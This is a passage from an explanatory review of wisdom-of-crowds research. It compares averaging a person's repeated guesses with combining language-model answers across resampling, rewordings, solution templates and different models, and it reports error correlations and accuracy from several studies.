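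In *Drawing Generalizable Conclusions From Multilevel Models*, Joshua Fiechter then challenged the main result. The original analysis let the average gain vary between questions, but not the instruction's effect on that gain. Each experiment had only 6 to 12 questions. With thousands of participants, a study can measure an instruction's effect on ten questions very precisely, but if the instruction helps a lot on three of them and not on the rest, the study is weak evidence of what it would do on another question. When Fiechter allowed for this variation, the overall benefit disappeared.

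Van de Calseyde and Efendić (2025), in *Disagreeing Perspectives Enhance Inner-Crowd Wisdom for Difficult (but Not Easy) Questions*, took up the criticism and wrote 120 questions. Each participant answered ten of them twice. The first two experiments, with almost 1,200 people each, had the following results:

| | Plain second guess | Guess as a disagreeing friend |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the two guesses | 0.74 and 0.77 | 0.33 and 0.33 |
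| Pairs that bracketed the truth | 21% and 18% | 36% and 42% |
| Reduction in mean squared error | 57 and 44 | 77 and 73 |

The instruction made the guesses disagree much more, more than halving their correlation and roughly doubling the rate of bracketing, but the gain in accuracy was uncertain. In the first experiment, the difference in accuracy was small enough to be due to chance, and in the second it barely reached statistical significance. The correlations are between the guesses rather than their errors, so they can't be used directly in the formula for averages.

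The benefit grew with the difficulty of the question. Van de Calseyde and Efendić ranked the 120 questions from easiest to hardest by the mean squared error of people's first guesses. With each rank, the gain from averaging rose by more than 2 with the disagreeing friend's guess and by 0.7 with a plain second guess. If both relations are linear, the friend's guess helps more than a plain second guess only from about the 40th or 50th question upwards, and on the easiest 25 or so, averaging it in is less accurate than keeping the first guess.

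Ranking questions this way requires already knowing the answers. The researchers found much the same pattern when they defined difficulty by how much first guesses varied from person to person, which can be measured without the answers if many people have guessed.

### Guessing what the public thinks

Fujisaki, Yang and Ueda (2023), in *On an effective and efficient method for exploiting the wisdom*, had some people give their own estimate and then estimate what people in general would answer. Others either followed the dialectical instruction or simply guessed again. In one experiment, 452 Japanese adults answered Vul and Pashler's eight questions online. In another, 90 students answered 20 questions in a laboratory.

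| Second guess | Gain, 452 adults | Gain, 90 students |
|---|---|---|
| Public opinion | 29 to 76 | 58 to 136 |
| Dialectical | 20 to 69 | −6 to 51 |
| Plain repetition | −1 to 34 | 20 to 64 |

These are 95% intervals for the reduction in mean squared error. The public-opinion and dialectical instructions did about equally well online, but the public-opinion instruction did clearly better in the laboratory. Its second guess also took less time, about 9 to 12 seconds compared with 14 to 23 for the dialectical instruction.

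There are two reasons to be cautious about the laboratory result. The students in the public-opinion group had made worse first guesses, with a mean squared error of roughly 545 compared with 475 in the other groups, so they had more error to remove. The analysis also does not let the effect of an instruction vary between questions, which is the weakness Fiechter found in the 2022 study.

Another 33 students gave their own estimate and then four estimates of public opinion. Averaging all five improved accuracy no more than averaging two had in the laboratory experiment. The four estimates of public opinion together were also closer to the student's own estimate than the single one had been.

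The students also gave final answers and rated their confidence. Their confidence in a first guess was unrelated to its accuracy. Confidence rose from the first guess to the final answer in every group, but only the public-opinion group's final answers were significantly more accurate than its first guesses.

### Reasoning from similar cases

The physicist Enrico Fermi was known for estimating unfamiliar quantities by breaking them into parts that were easier to guess. Gomilsek and colleagues tested a loose version of this in their experiment on animals. Some participants thought of two similar animals they knew well, estimated the same property for those, and used the results to revise their first estimate. Others either followed the dialectical instruction or were free to keep or change their answer. Half of each group saw their first estimates.

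The researchers calculated the median percentage change for each person, as Herzog and Hertwig had in 2009.

| Second guess | Median gain | Median of zero | Median loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argue against the first estimate | 44% | 22% | 34% |
| Compare similar animals | 29% | 60% | 11% |
| Keep or change freely | 15% | 81% | 4% |

The figures are percentages of participants. Arguing produced the most gains but also by far the most losses. Comparing similar animals left most people's median at zero, but among the rest, gains outnumbered losses by almost three to one.

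Which instruction looks better depends again on the calculation. When all participants were included, comparing animals reduced error by an average of 2.6% for people who saw their first estimates and 3.9% for those who did not, while the dialectical instruction was indistinguishable from the control. But Herzog and Hertwig had used only the middle 60% of participants to limit the influence of extreme results. With that method, the gains from comparing animals fell to 0.3% and 1.0%, and the dialectical instruction did better, at 1.6% and 1.4%. The method excluded many of the people whom comparing animals helped most. In both calculations, chance could explain the difference between the two instructions.

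Another person remained the better source of a second guess in all six groups. Averaging with someone else's first estimate was more accurate in about half of the comparisons, averaging with one's own second estimate was more accurate in 41% to 44%, and the rest were ties.

### What more guesses and more time can buy

The casino competitions show how much one person can gain by guessing more often or waiting longer between guesses. Van Dolder and van den Assem grouped visitors who had entered at least five guesses by the median time between them. When that time was half a day or less, averaging five guesses from one visitor was as accurate as averaging single guesses from 1.3 to 1.4 people. When it was more than six days, five guesses were equivalent to 1.7 to 1.9 people, and an unlimited number would have been equivalent to 1.9 to 2.5. These figures include the effect of what visitors learned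 between guesses.

When time is short, people can make several quick guesses instead of waiting to make a second one. Five guesses in rapid succession were about as good as, or better than, two guesses made more than six days apart.

Like the Basel students, the visitors did not get the full benefit of averaging their own guesses. In 2013 the mean squared error on the logarithmic scale was 3.12 for first guesses, 2.73 for second guesses and 2.47 for the average of the two. A visitor could have entered that average as the next guess. Later guesses improved, but by less than averaging would have achieved.

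### When a second guess pays

For absolute errors, averaging two guesses improves on their mean error only when they bracket the truth, and then by exactly the smaller of the two errors. Over many questions, this gives

gain over the first guess = (bracketing rate × mean smaller error in bracketing pairs) − half the extra error of the second guess

In the 2014 experiment, bracketing improved the average of the two estimates by about 0.65 points for students who simply estimated again, but their second estimates were 1.2 points worse than their first, which worsened the average by 0.6 points, leaving almost no net gain. For students who argued after their first estimate, bracketing improved the average by about 0.9 points, and the worse second estimates worsened it by 0.5.

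Averaging a first guess with a disagreeing friend's guess helps on hard questions but does harm on easy ones, because the first guess on an easy question is usually already close. Arguing against a good estimate is risky for the same reason. If the first guess is 2 points too high and the friend's is 40 points too low, the average is off by 19. If the first guess is 40 points too high and the friend's is 20 points too low, the average is off by only 10.

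Errors that everyone shares are harder to remove. Van Dolder and van den Assem divide the error of a guess into a part common to all visitors (μ), a part that recurs in one person's guesses (with variance τ²) and noise (with variance σ²). If guesses do not improve with practice, the expected squared errors are

average of t guesses by one person: μ² + τ² + σ²/t

average of one guess from each of T people: μ² + (τ² + σ²)/T

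Adding more guesses or people cannot remove μ², and neither can bracketing if the common error is large enough to put nearly every guess on the same side of the truth.

The geometric mean of the crowd's guesses was 19% too low in 2013, 32% too low in 2014 and 86% too high in 2015. It was closer to the truth than 90% of individual guesses in 2013 and 84% in 2014, but only about half in 2015. The container held imitation pearls in 2013, pearls and diamonds in 2014, and casino chips in 2015. Anyone who had adjusted the 2015 estimate upwards because the previous two were too low would have made its error larger.

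## The case for asking one model in several ways

People who argue against their first estimate sometimes recall facts they had left out. Some researchers expect something similar from language models. A model learns from text by a great many people, and on this view any one answer uses only part of what it has learned. Different wordings, interpretations or solution methods should bring out other parts. In *Probing LLM World Models*, Chuang, Narendran and colleagues (2025) accept that a single model is not a true crowd, but they compare its repeated answers to the repeated guesses that Vul and Pashler collected from one person.

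Asking one model in several ways could plausibly make its errors less correlated, because each word it writes depends on the words before it. A solution that opens with an equation will probably continue with algebra, while one that opens with a rough estimate will probably continue with round numbers, and the two can go wrong in different places.

### Several answers to the same prompt

Since 2022, the standard way to combine several answers from one model has been self-consistency, which picks the most frequent answer. Later researchers refined it, for example by giving more weight to answers in which the model is more confident, or by stopping once the first few answers agree. But estimates of a quantity rarely repeat exactly, so which number appears most often may be due to chance.

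Chuang and colleagues tried the median instead. They asked ten models 15 questions about how many marbles, M&Ms or quarters fit into containers such as a measuring cup, and collected 30 answers to each question. They also asked 230 students and kept the answers of those who knew the objects well, about 65 per question.

| | Median | Most frequent answer | Mean | One answer at temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
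| Students | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.91 | – |
| GPT-4 | 1.00 | 1.07 | 1.29 | 1.04 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.49 | 1.07 | 3.12 | 6.55 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 1.57 | 28.11 | 80.40 | 12.81 |

The figures are average errors, expressed as fractions of the true number. The median did best for all ten models, and for some by a wide margin. Mixtral gave 30 different answers between 0 and 73,384 when asked how many marbles fill a one-cup measure. Their median was 81, and the true number is 62.

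Most of this gain comes from discarding absurd answers. GPT-4 gave few of them, and its median was hardly better than its single answer. Answering zero to every question would also give an error of 1.00.

The same pattern appears in a second set of 15 questions. Each gave a figure for one period, such as Tesla's quarterly revenue, and asked for the figure a year later. The medians of most models were off by 8% to 10%. GPT-4's median and its single answer were both off by 8%. Repeating the earlier figure would have given an average error of about 8.5%.

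Taking the median did not remove errors that recurred in most of the answers. Chuang and colleagues also had the models predict Kamala Harris's share of the vote in each American state in 2024. One Llama model's medians translated into 194 electoral votes for Donald Trump, who won 312. The other ways of combining the answers, and the single answer, gave him between 148 and 191. The median's advantage was less consistent for the German election of 2025.

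The median is therefore a sensible default for numerical estimates, especially from a model that sometimes makes very large errors. But all 30 answers came from the same prompt, so the experiment doesn't show whether changing the prompt would have helped more.

### Rewording the question

The smallest kind of reframing is a paraphrase, which changes the words but not the meaning. If a model responded only to meaning, paraphrasing would be no different from resampling. *ReliableEval* (Lior, Habba and colleagues, 2025) tested five leading models of the time on many paraphrases and found that even GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were substantially sensitive to the wording.

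Messing (2026) explains in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that adding data reduces some of the uncertainty in a result, but not the part that comes from the choice of prompt. If a researcher relies on a single wording, more data narrows the usual confidence interval around a figure that another wording might have shifted, so the interval misses the true value more often.

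The formula for the casino guesses can be adapted to show what several wordings might gain. Suppose the error of an answer consists of a part that is the same under every wording (μ), a part that depends on the wording (with variance ω²) and sampling noise (with variance σ²). If the wordings are equally good on average and their effects are independent, the expected squared errors are

average of k answers to one wording: μ² + ω² + σ²/k

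average of one answer to each of k wordings: μ² + (ω² + σ²)/k

Rewording reduces the squared error by ω²(1 − 1/k) more than resampling does. The case for asking in several ways therefore depends on ω² being large compared with μ². Sensitivity to wording shows that ω² is not zero, but μ² can't be inferred from it. If the original wording is better than its paraphrases, averaging in their answers can make the result worse.

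Changing the example in a prompt works in a similar way. In *Stable LLM Ensemble*, Niimi (2025) had a small Llama model rate 1,000 restaurant reviews from one to five stars. Each of five prompts contained a different review with its correct rating, and Niimi took the median of the five answers. One version used randomly selected examples, while in the other a program sorted the reviews into five groups by meaning and took the most typical review from each.

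| Examples | Temperature | Average error of the five prompts | Error of the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.8 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Random | 1.5 | 0.88 | 0.57 |
| Typical | 0.8 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Typical | 1.5 | 0.89 | 0.51 |

The errors are root mean squares, in stars. Single answers were much worse at the higher temperature, but the median answer from the five prompts with typical examples was the most accurate result. It was also more accurate than the best of those prompts alone, which had an error of 0.54. The less accurate judgments gave a better combined judgment here because their errors differed enough.

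Each version used only one set of five examples, so the advantage of typical examples could be due to luck in the selection. Every prompt also had both its own example and its own random draw, so the results do not separate the effect of the examples from the effect of resampling.

### Interpreting the question in different ways

A larger change is to vary what the question means. "Is Turkey in Europe?" could be about geography, history or membership of the European Union, and a model that answers immediately uses one reading without identifying it. In *Diverse LLMs or Diverse Question Interpretations?*, Rosales and Miret (2025) took a random sample of questions from BoolQ, a widely used collection of yes/no questions, and judged a third of them ambiguous.

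The researchers had GPT-3.5 write three interpretations of each question. They gave all three to the same model, told it to add relevant facts before answering, and took the majority answer. For comparison, they gave one interpretation to three different models and again took the majority answer. They used three GPT models and three Llama models, with questions from BoolQ, PubMedQA (medical research) and StrategyQA (multi-step reasoning).

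Rosales and Miret conclude that voting across interpretations works better than voting across models. Compared with the most accurate member of each group, voting across interpretations was on average 1.4 points worse for the GPT models and 11.1 points better for the Llama models. Voting across models was 3.7 points worse for GPT and 10.5 points worse for Llama.

The individual scores support a narrower conclusion. In all six combinations of dataset and model family, one model's vote across interpretations beat the vote across all three models, but the votes of the other two models did not. Someone would therefore need to know which model to ask. GPT-4 was the right choice on two of the three datasets:

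| Dataset | GPT-4, original question | GPT-4, vote across three interpretations | Vote across three GPT models |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 80.4% | 77.9% | 77.3% |
| PubMedQA | 68.5% | 81.8% | 92.8% |
| StrategyQA | 74.9% | 69.7% | 68.0% |

On those two datasets, GPT-4 did even better when it answered the original question once. Across all six models and three datasets, voting across interpretations beat answering the original question in nine of 18 cases.

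The large gain for the Llama models is also doubtful. On StrategyQA, Llama 2 scored 9%, 7% and 8% on the three interpretations, far below the 50% expected from guessing, presumably because many of its replies contained no clear yes or no. Even with no overlap between the three sets of correct answers, they would cover only 24% of the questions, yet the vote scored 54%. Missing answers must therefore have been counted differently in the vote than in the individual scores.

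Rosales and Miret also did not report results for one model answering the original question three times. Without that baseline, any gain could come from having three answers, or from the additional facts, rather than from the different interpretations.

### Giving the model different methods of solution

Yu and colleagues did include that baseline, and measured both the error correlation and the accuracy of the vote. They first resampled Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, up to 32 times on each of 500 grade-school word problems from the GSM8K collection. Whether one answer to a problem was right had a correlation of 0.59 with whether another was, so eight answers were worth 1.55 independent votes and 32 were worth 1.67. Voting over 32 answers raised accuracy from 79% for a single answer to 82%. If the answers had been independent, the vote would almost always have been right.

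To predict the actual figure, Yu and colleagues assumed that the model has a different chance of success on each problem, and that these chances follow a beta distribution. This is a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, which follow from the accuracy p and the correlation ρ:

α = p(1 − ρ)/ρ and β = (1 − p)(1 − ρ)/ρ

For Qwen, α is about 0.56 and β about 0.15. Both are below 1, so the curve is highest at its two ends, meaning the model solves most problems either nearly every time or hardly ever. More votes make little difference to either kind. For three small models, the predicted voting accuracy was within 1.5 points of the actual accuracy. When Yu and colleagues fitted the curve to four answers per problem and used it to predict the accuracy of 32-answer votes on other problems, the error was between 3 and 5 points.

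They then replaced the single prompt with eight templates, each asking for a different method. For mathematics, the templates told the model to

- reason step by step,
- set up equations,
- estimate first and then solve precisely,
- break the problem into parts,
- work backwards from a hypothetical answer,
- check the solution by substituting it back,
- show only the key steps, or
- explain the solution as if to a student.

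Other tasks had their own sets of templates. One template for multiple-choice questions had the model eliminate wrong options first. Yu and colleagues tested five small and medium-sized models on 12 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and compared one answer from each template with eight answers to a single prompt.

The templates lowered the error correlation in 55 of the 60 combinations of model and benchmark, and in 37 the reduction was too large to be due to chance. The average reduction was 16%, which made eight answers worth about 0.3 more independent votes. The reduction averaged 34% on GSM8K, the largest of any benchmark, but only 8% on MATH, a collection of harder mathematics problems. This is good evidence that changing the method changes some of the errors.

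The accuracy of the votes fell by about 0.8 points on average over all 60 combinations. Averaged over the ten combinations in each of six subject areas, the change ranged from a loss of 1.9 points in science and general knowledge to a gain of 0.8 in programming.

One reason is that some templates made single answers less accurate. On GSM8K, the templates cut the correlation between Qwen2.5-7B's answers from 0.59 to 0.31, so eight answers were worth about 2.5 independent votes instead of 1.6. But the average accuracy of a single answer fell from 79% to 71%, and the accuracy of the vote fell by one to two points. The cases below contrast two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and HotpotQA, the second of which requires the model to combine several facts. In each pair of figures, the first is for one prompt and the second is for eight templates.

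| Model and benchmark | Single answer correct | Correlation | Vote correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, HotpotQA | 50.9%, 50.6% | 0.59, 0.37 | 51.0%, 54.8% |
| Qwen 32B, HotpotQA | 80.4%, 80.3% | 0.79, 0.64 | 80.2%, 83.5% |
| Qwen 32B, TriviaQA | 67.1%, 63.8% | 0.84, 0.76 | 67.4%, 63.4% |
| Mistral 7B, TriviaQA | 28.6%, 25.9% | 0.61, 0.36 | 26.9%, 23.3% |

In the first two rows, the templates kept single answers as accurate as before and the vote gained more than three points, as supporters of reframing would predict. In the third row, single answers lost three points and the vote lost four.

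The last row also reflects how Yu and colleagues scored the votes. They counted a vote as right only if more than half of the eight answers were correct, with half credit for a tie. When single answers are usually wrong, lower correlation makes a correct majority rarer. If each answer is right 26% of the time, the vote is right 26% of the time when all eight are right or wrong together, but only about 8% of the time when they are independent. Self-consistency, which picks the most frequent answer, can still succeed when most answers are wrong, if the wrong answers differ from each other. The experiment may therefore understate how much templates can help on questions with many possible answers.

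Better instructions may account for much of the largest gains, and they would have helped without any voting. On DROP, which tests arithmetic and counting based on a passage of text, the templates raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B's vote by about 15 points, but the average accuracy of a single answer also rose, from 56% to 65%.

Since some templates worked better than others, Yu and colleagues also tried giving the better ones more weight. This raised the vote's score by 4.4 points in the seven combinations where the templates differed most, and by 1.1 points on average in the rest. They calculated the weights from the same questions they used to score the votes, so these are optimistic estimates.

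### When different prompts push answers the same way

Templates can also raise the error correlation. The clearest case was Qwen2.5-0.5B, the smallest model, whose error correlation on WinoGrande rose from 0.23 to 0.43. Each WinoGrande question is a sentence with a gap and two options, A and B. The model was right about half the time, which is roughly chance level, and with the templates it chose B in 77% of its answers, although A and B were correct equally often.

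A shared preference for one letter makes errors correlate even if the answers don't depend on the question. A model that always chose B would be right when the answer is B and wrong otherwise, so any two of its answers to the same question would be right or wrong together. If it chose B at random 77% of the time, it would have a 77% chance of being right on the half of the questions whose answer is B and a 23% chance on the other half. That alone produces a correlation of about 0.29, roughly two thirds of the measured value.

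The eight templates asked the model to consider the context, eliminate one option or use real-world knowledge. The model was too weak at the task for these instructions to bring out different knowledge, so its answers mostly shared a habit of choosing B. Swapping the order of the two answers in half the prompts would make that habit favour each answer equally often, which rewording the instructions cannot do.

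Most current models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, but the five models in the main experiment do not. In an appendix, Yu and colleagues tested one that does, Qwen3.5-9B, on 300 GSM8K problems. Single answers were right 93% of the time and a vote of eight was right 97% of the time, but votes of 16 or 32 did no better. The correlation was 0.38, lower than for the older models, which made 32 answers equivalent to about 2.5 independent votes. Part of the gain from voting came from making up for the 5% of attempts that reached the length limit before finishing and were counted as wrong. All the answers came from resampling one prompt, so the appendix does not show whether templates help a reasoning model.

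### Small changes still matter to strong models

Newer evidence shows that the strongest models remain sensitive to the details of a question. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) contains 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three variants that, for example, rename the people, reorder the clauses or change the layout of the picture. Kelly and colleagues asked each of 18 models every question six times.

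The five best models answered between 96% and 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. With four tries at each question, they got all 16 answers in a family right for only 80.5% to 92.4% of families, with an average of 85.8%. One wrong answer fails the whole family, so a small error rate per answer leads to a much larger failure rate per family.

For the strongest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, changing the question mattered far more than asking it again. On average, it had a 97.5% chance of answering a question correctly on all four tries and a 97.9% chance of answering it correctly at least once, so resampling could correct very few of its wrong answers. But it answered at least one question correctly in every family of four related questions, so when it kept failing on one question, it could still solve a similar one.

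Failure on one question also did little to predict failure on others in its family. For the 12 best models, the correlation within families was between 0.09 and 0.20. When one of these models made any mistakes in a family, they were usually all on a single question. Kelly and colleagues conclude that the top models rarely fail such questions for lack of the underlying ability. This fits the view that one answer may not show what a model can do.

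It is weaker evidence for combining answers. The variants may have different correct answers, since a new picture may contain a different number of mugs, so the four answers cannot simply go into one vote. Some variants may also be harder. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, which accounted for 78 wrong answers in 108 tries, while the other three questions together produced 11. Kelly and colleagues also kept only questions that at least one of a group of earlier models had answered wrongly, so everyday questions probably cause fewer such failures.

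### Varying the prompt systematically

*Opinion Fuzzing*, a proposal on the forum LessWrong, describes a procedure for asking a question in several ways. The name refers to fuzzing in software testing, where programmers feed a program many varied inputs to see how it behaves. The user puts the question to several models, in 4 to 20 wordings and with several personas, and then examines how the answers vary with the model, wording and persona.

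The proposal illustrates this with an invented forecast of whether the United States will have more than 500 gigawatts of solar capacity by 2030. Twenty wordings, five models and four personas make 400 combinations. In the example, the median probability is 62% and most answers lie between 35% and 85%. Asking whether the target "is achievable" raises the estimates by about 12 points, which someone who used only that wording would not notice. At the prices in *Opinion Fuzzing*, 400 short answers cost between $0.11 and $3.80, depending on the model.

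Because every wording appears with every model and persona, the user can estimate the effect of each separately. Another version starts with 50 varied queries, has a model look for anomalies in the answers, and uses another 300 queries to investigate them. It can be useful to know that a forecast moves by 12 points when the wording changes, even if averaging the answers improves accuracy only slightly.

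However, the variation between answers does not show which is right. The wording with "achievable" may inflate the forecast, or the other wordings may depress it, and only outcomes can distinguish the two. The example describes its adjusted estimate as better calibrated, meaning that such probabilities would match more closely how often the events happen, but showing that would take many forecasts with known results.

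The proposal cites real cases from forecasting tournaments run by Metaculus. In the last quarter of 2024, 76% of prize winners asked a model repeatedly and took the mean or median. The best entry combined three answers from GPT-4o with five from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, dropped the two most extreme and averaged the other six. These entries used resampling, and the best one also used a second model, so they are not evidence that new wordings or personas help. The proposal says personas should be tested before they become a core part of the method. It also warns that if every model lacks the information needed to answer a question, they may all give nearly the same wrong answer.

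## The case that a model's errors come with its training, so a different model is needed

Training sets a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it continues a text. A prompt changes the text but not the weights. Some people therefore doubt that one model can supply several useful opinions. If the training text repeated a common mistake, or lacked a fact needed to answer a question, they argue that rewording the question fixes neither problem. On this view, judgments with different errors have to come from a model with different training, from evidence the first model did not have, or from people.

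Even if this view is right, prompts can have some effect. The view holds that the error common to all wordings (μ in the formula for averaging over several wordings) is much larger than the part that depends on the wording (ω). *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier finding of this kind. Wu and colleagues found that programs written by one model varied less than the programs it had learned from, and that changing the temperature or the prompt did not restore the variety.

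### How much error nine models share

The nine judges that Kohli found to be worth about 2.2 independent votes came from seven developers. They mostly did natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or leaves it open. From each of three datasets, Kohli selected 1,000 items that 100 people had already labelled, and took the most common human label as correct. In one of the three, AlphaNLI, the judges chose the better of two explanations. In a fourth dataset, RewardBench, they chose the better of two chatbot replies, and the correct answers came with the dataset.

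| Dataset | Average error correlation | Independent votes | Panel correct | Best single model correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.39 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 0.35 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.33 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | 0.44 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

A simulation of nine independent judges with the same error rates as the panel's judges predicted 94% accuracy on MNLI, 22 percentage points more than the panel achieved. Item difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed about each item, explained only 7% to 14% of the gap.

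Kohli then repeated the MNLI test with other prompts and settings. Rewording the prompt, listing the labels in reverse order or raising the temperature from 0 to 0.5 left the correlation between 0.39 and 0.40. Telling the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. Kohli concludes that the correlation does not come from the choice of prompt.

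That supports the view that errors come with training. Kohli gave all nine models the same new prompt each time, so the results show that different models err together whichever of these prompts they get. But Kohli does not report whether each model's errors under the new prompt match its errors under the old one, which someone with only one model needs to know. Kohli also leaves open whether personas or worked examples would change the correlation.

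### What agreement is worth as assurance

All nine models gave the same label on 319 of the 1,000 MNLI items, and that label was correct 90.9% of the time. When at least one model disagreed, the majority label was correct only 63.1% of the time. Unanimity is therefore useful evidence that a label is correct, but all nine models gave the same wrong label on 29 items, which independent judges would almost never do even once.

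When the nine models agreed, their answer was about as reliable as one shared by two independent judges. The models were right on 67.5% of the items on average. Two independent judges with that accuracy, whose mistakes were split evenly between the two wrong labels, would agree on the right label 45.6% of the time and on a wrong one 5.3% of the time. They would therefore be right in about 90% of the cases where they agreed.

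Every model differed from the most common human label on 51 items. Some of these shared mistakes are debatable, since 36 of them came from the third of the items on which people disagreed most. But the models also shared a tendency to answer "contradiction". That answer made up about half of these mistakes, though it was the correct label for only 16.5% of all items.

Shared errors also distort the results when one model grades another. Kim and colleagues graded models against a strong model's answers and found that this overstated the accuracy of weaker models. If both models make the same mistake, the grader counts it as correct. The effect was often larger for models from the grader's own developer.

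Unanimity was more reliable on a more factual task. For *SynthAVE* (2026), Scarinci, Negri and colleagues generated 12,726 product descriptions in four languages, each paired with a claim such as "colour: silver". Seven models, with three prompts each, judged whether the description supported the claim, contradicted it or did neither. All 21 judgments agreed on 36% of the products. An expert checked 100 of these cases and overturned none. A second expert, who could not see the earlier verdicts, agreed.

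Even with no errors in 100 cases, the true error rate could be as high as 3%. In these cases, the unanimous answer also matched the label that the researchers had chosen before generating the description, a check that most panels lack.

### Three prompts or three models

The product judgments also let us compare changing the prompt with changing the model. One prompt gave a plain instruction, another added structure and examples, and another assigned a role with detailed guidelines. The average error correlation was 0.53 between two prompts to the same model and 0.34 between two different models. At those values, judgments from any number of prompts to one model would be worth at most 1.9 independent judgments, and judgments from any number of models at most 2.9. Over all pairs the correlation was 0.36, so the 21 judgments were worth about 2.6 independent ones.

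| Panel | Judgments | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One model, one prompt | 1 | 88.0% |
| One model, three prompts | 3 | 89.9% |
| Three models, same prompt | 3 | 91.8% |
| Seven models, same prompt | 7 | 93.2% |
| Three models, three prompts each | 9 | 93.7% |
| Seven models, three prompts each | 21 | 95.2% |

Three judgments from three different models gained 3.8 points over a single judgment, while three judgments from one model with three different prompts gained 1.9. This is good evidence that adding another model usually helps more than adding another prompt. But even with all seven models on the panel, using three prompts instead of one added two points.

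The averages exaggerate the difference for someone who already uses a strong model. Single judges ranged from 76.3% to 92.1% correct, so a panel of several models often makes up for a weak one's errors. But the best result for one model with three prompts was 92.9%, and the best for three models with one prompt was 93.4%. Scarinci and colleagues did not test repeated answers to the same prompt, so we don't know how much of the gain from three prompts came simply from having three answers. Probably little of it did, because repeated answers at their temperature of 0.1 would have been nearly identical.

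The full panel's lead over the best single judge, 95.2% to 92.1%, could in principle come entirely from wrong labels. Experts reviewed only the 11% of cases in which the panel's majority contradicted the label chosen in advance. In all other cases, that label counted as correct, and so did the panel. From their audit, Scarinci and colleagues estimate that about 2% of all the final labels are wrong. A single judge who gave the right answer in those cases was marked wrong, while the panel was marked right.

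### Repeated samples and copies

Talebirad, Parsaee and colleagues (2026), in *Wisdom of the Machines*, compared answers from several models with repeated answers from one. They showed photographs to three models and asked for a person's weight, an object's weight or a product's price, with 100 photographs for each task. For the two weight tasks, they asked each model 75 times per photograph, at five temperatures.

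The median of three answers, one from each model at temperature 0, was closer to the truth than 68% of individual guesses. The median of all 225 answers was not significantly better. Models can have opposite biases. For one photograph, two models underestimated the person's weight and the third overestimated it.

Some single models had a smaller error than the three-model median on particular tasks, but none was best on every task. Talebirad and colleagues varied the temperature but not the wording, so their result is about resampling. They also tested the effect of adding evidence to the prompt. Adding the product's title cut the three-model median's typical pricing error from 88% to 45%, but adding a person's height or an object's dimensions made no significant difference. The title presumably helped because the main source of uncertainty had been which product it was.

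Discussion does not seem to make copies of one model more useful to each other. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026) had small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google estimate how many disks were in a jar. Groups of three then exchanged short messages for up to ten rounds until they agreed on a number. When each group contained all three models, the squared error on a logarithmic scale fell from 0.195 for the average of the initial estimates to 0.164 for the agreed estimate.

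Groups of three copies of the same model showed no significant gain for any model tested. The result was the same when the models rated papers submitted to a machine-learning conference and the researchers compared the ratings with the conference's decisions. This is probably because the copies' opening answers differ only by chance, so no copy has an argument that the others could not have produced. But all the copies had the same instructions, so the experiment does not show whether copies with different instructions or evidence would have given each other more new information.

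### Teams of forecasters

Aitchison and colleagues looked for the best way to combine five forecasts per question. They used 113 yes/no questions from a Metaculus tournament and five models, including a version of gpt-oss-120b with extra training on forecasting. The best combination was two forecasts from that version and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4.

This result alone does not show that mixing models is better, because the rules allowed at most three forecasts from any model, which ruled out single-model teams. In a second test without this limit, Aitchison and colleagues tried every mixture of three models' forecasts in steps of 5%, including 100% of one model. The best mixture was 56% from the specially trained model, 26% from Gemini and 18% from GPT-5.

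Scores in this test run from 0 for always answering 50% to 100 for perfect foresight. Mixing Gemini and GPT-5 gained at most 0.6 points over the better of the two. Adding the specially trained model gained about 2.7 points, as one would expect if models trained differently make different errors.

Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model, but leaving it out of the five-forecast team worsened the team's score by 1.7 points, more than leaving out any other model. Leaving out either GPT-5 or Gemini worsened it by less than 0.1, because the rest of the team could make up for the loss. These figures are rough, since Aitchison and colleagues chose the best teams and mixtures using the same questions they scored them on, and they give no confidence intervals.

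### Different models share errors too

The main objection to changing models is that another model may make nearly the same mistakes. Combining GPT-5 and Gemini achieved little, even though they come from different companies.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 Metaculus questions with known outcomes. The models' errors had an average pairwise correlation of 0.77, which makes the three forecasts worth about 1.2 independent ones. Leaving out questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training did not lower the correlation.

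This figure overstates how alike the models are. Spiro defines the error as the forecast minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so every forecaster's error includes the same outcome. If two people independently picked random probabilities between 30% and 70%, and half of the events happened, their errors would still have a correlation of about 0.95. The correlation correctly predicts how little averaging will help, but much of it comes from the uncertainty of the events rather than from anything the models learned.

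The direction of the errors is clearer evidence of a shared bias. All three models overestimated how often events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Spiro suggests that they learned this from people. Before ChatGPT appeared, human forecasters on the site tended to overestimate in the same subject areas as the models. With only five areas to compare, though, this could be a coincidence.

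Kim and colleagues avoided the shared-outcome problem by looking only at multiple-choice questions that both models had answered wrongly. On one set of questions, given to 71 models, two models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On another set, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Tempting wrong options and mistakes in the answer key would produce some of this agreement even between models with nothing in common.

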